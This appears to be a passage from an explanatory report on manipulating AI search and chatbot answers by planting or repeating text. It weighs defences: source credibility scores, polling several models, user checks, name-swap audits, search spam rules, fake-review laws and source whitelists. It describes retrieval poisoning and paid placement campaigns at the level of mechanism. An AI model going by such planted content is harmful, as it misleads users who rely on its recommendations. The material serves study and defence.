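Other defences share this weakness. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that methods that combine documents often assume malicious ones are a limited minority. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down). *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that two earlier credibility-based methods got much worse as the share of misinformation rose, while its own method, which judges individual statements instead of whole documents, stayed fairly stable.

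Giving the model a reliability score for each source may not be enough either, because models don't always use such scores sensibly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time, which should have moved them away from it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes sources as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A source described as 90% reliable misled Gemma in 58.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% for one described as 20% reliable. GPT-5.4's behaviour hardly changed with the stated reliability.

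Models also have trouble scoring credibility themselves. In pilot tests for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), they struggled to tell sites of medium credibility from good and bad ones. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess each document's trustworthiness before it answered raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Asking several models

A user who doubts one chatbot might ask four others. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such polling makes answers more truthful in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions and collected 25 answers per question from each. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of the majority of a model's 25 answers. BoolQ contains factual questions and Humanity's Last Exam expert-level ones.

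| Model | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, majority | Humanity's Last Exam, single answer | Humanity's Last Exam, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Pooling all five models didn't help consistently either, and neither did four more elaborate rules, such as weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence. One of these rules picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It works for people when an informed minority expects the majority to be wrong, but the models rarely had such a minority. The models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging what was true.

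A majority vote among models relies on their errors being independent, but models tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of math problems, when more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance when choosing among four letters after a random string of characters. That could reflect a shared bias toward certain letters, so it is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

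The study used only 100 questions from BoolQ and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Humanity's Last Exam also consists of questions that leading models had got wrong, which helps explain why accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, concludes that agreement among models shouldn't count as proof, though it may be a useful warning that a question needs checking.

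*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Users don't usually know in advance which model is best, so the vote could still be a reasonable choice for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random.

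Polling can work well when wrong answers tend to differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and several models helped to select among them. On one reasoning benchmark, their consensus picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, while the first model's most frequent answer was correct 36.7% of the time. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the models are less likely to make the same mistake.

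### What a user can do

Stating needs and constraints gives a model a basis for its recommendations besides a familiar name, and it brought previously missing brands into the cordless drill lists. It works only if the available text covers the need. "Which drill suits occasional home use?" may produce a different answer from "Which drill is best?", but both answers could still come from articles by people who never tested a drill.

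Users can also ask for links to the original test, trial or official document behind a recommendation, then open them. This is more useful than asking why the model chose something, since Llama-3.1-70B usually failed to identify the passage that mattered most to its own answer. If eight articles praise a laptop's battery, but seven quote the manufacturer and one reports its own test, the reader has two sources to weigh, the article that ran the test and the manufacturer, which has an interest in selling the laptop.

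In Beijing Youth Daily, the AI specialist Lian Yunbo warned that answers may be planted if several chatbots describe a new brand as an established favorite in very similar words, or if the cited pages are secondhand accounts and marketing articles that cite one another. Readers who rely on these signs will miss a campaign that varies its wording. Checking also takes time, and many people use chatbots to save time.

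### Audits, moderation and search rules

People outside the AI companies can test for some of these effects. In a name-swap audit, the auditor changes only a product's name and compares the recommendations, as Monaco and colleagues did with the Asics shoe. The auditor must also rerun the original prompt to allow for chance variation. An auditor would need about 1,400 runs with each name to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in how often a model recommends a product.

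A change in a model's answer after a name swap isn't always a fault, because a name can carry real information. For example, ChatGPT's model rated a cable company lower in a test about fiber internet. Name swaps also measure name recognition, so an audit of volume would instead have to vary the number of pages that repeat a claim.

Forum moderators can remove planted posts before a search tool finds them, but a 13-word recommendation from a company looks much like one from a customer. The ban in r/Biohackers meant its moderators didn't have to tell the two apart, but it also kept out honest accounts of side effects.

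Search engines can act on a larger scale, since AI search tools often rely on their rankings. Since 2024, Google's spam policies have forbidden producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and placing outside content on an established site to exploit that site's standing. Enforcing the second ban can hurt publishers who depend on such content for income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was treating news publishers unfairly.

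### The law on fake reviews and hidden promotion

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans companies from suggesting that a review site they control is independent. Under the commission's Endorsement Guides, people who promote a product should disclose payments and other ties to the seller.

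Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states enforce through national law, it is always illegal to pass off paid promotion as editorial content or to pose as a consumer. Since May 2022, the ban has also covered posting fake reviews or paying others to post them.

China's advertising and unfair competition laws have similar rules, as an official of the China Advertising Association explained to Beijing Youth Daily. The country's internet regulator has also made "AI data poisoning" a main target of an enforcement campaign. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that the key legal question is whether the information is false, and that invented praise can be as illegal as invented criticism. Authorities have punished few companies so far, which Fu attributes partly to local officials' unfamiliarity with the practice.

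A case can be hard to prove. Lian points out that each article in a campaign may look like ordinary marketing, and the pattern appears only when someone reads the articles together. A chatbot's answer may also change before anyone records it.

All these laws target false or disguised promotion. A company that openly publishes a thousand accurate articles about its own product breaks none of them, even if the articles crowd out a better product whose maker published only one.

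### The cost of trusting established sources

Giving more weight to established sources is the obvious defence against planted text, and some companies already do it. According to the advertising association official, DeepSeek puts government sites, central media, reports from authoritative institutions and brands' registered official sites in its top tier, and treats self-published accounts without a news licence as high-risk. Under this system, a large manufacturer's description of its own coffee maker would rank above a careful test by an independent blogger.

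Some Chinese journalists and academics want the government to go further and publish a list of approved sources for AI models. Such a list could keep out many invented products, but it would also give the listed sources considerable power over what models treat as true. Sources can sell that power, and one GEO provider told Beijing Youth Daily that it buys space on news sites because models give established media more weight.

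Schuster and colleagues generally favor trust in institutions, but warn that industries can capture institutions through lobbying, and that members of marginalized groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official view that drowns them out. New companies and little-known researchers simply have no record to judge.

Weighting sources by their accuracy on checked claims instead of their fame would reduce this problem. With the formula from the coin example, (k + 1)/(n + 2), a newcomer that was right on both of its checked claims gets an estimated accuracy of 75%, and an established source that was right on 90 of 100 gets 89%. The established source still counts for more, but the newcomer has some influence and can catch up. Someone has to check the claims, though, and an attacker can build a good record and then use it to spread a lie.

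A search tool can also report a disagreement instead of choosing a side. For the office manager, it could state that many company guides recommend changing passwords every 90 days, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises against it, and why. Such an answer takes longer to read and could give a fringe claim more attention than it deserves.

Before official guidance changed, only a minority argued against scheduled password changes. A system that kept the largest consistent group of documents would have left out their argument, and a list of approved sources might have too. They based their argument on evidence about how people choose new passwords, which a reader could have examined without counting how many websites agreed.
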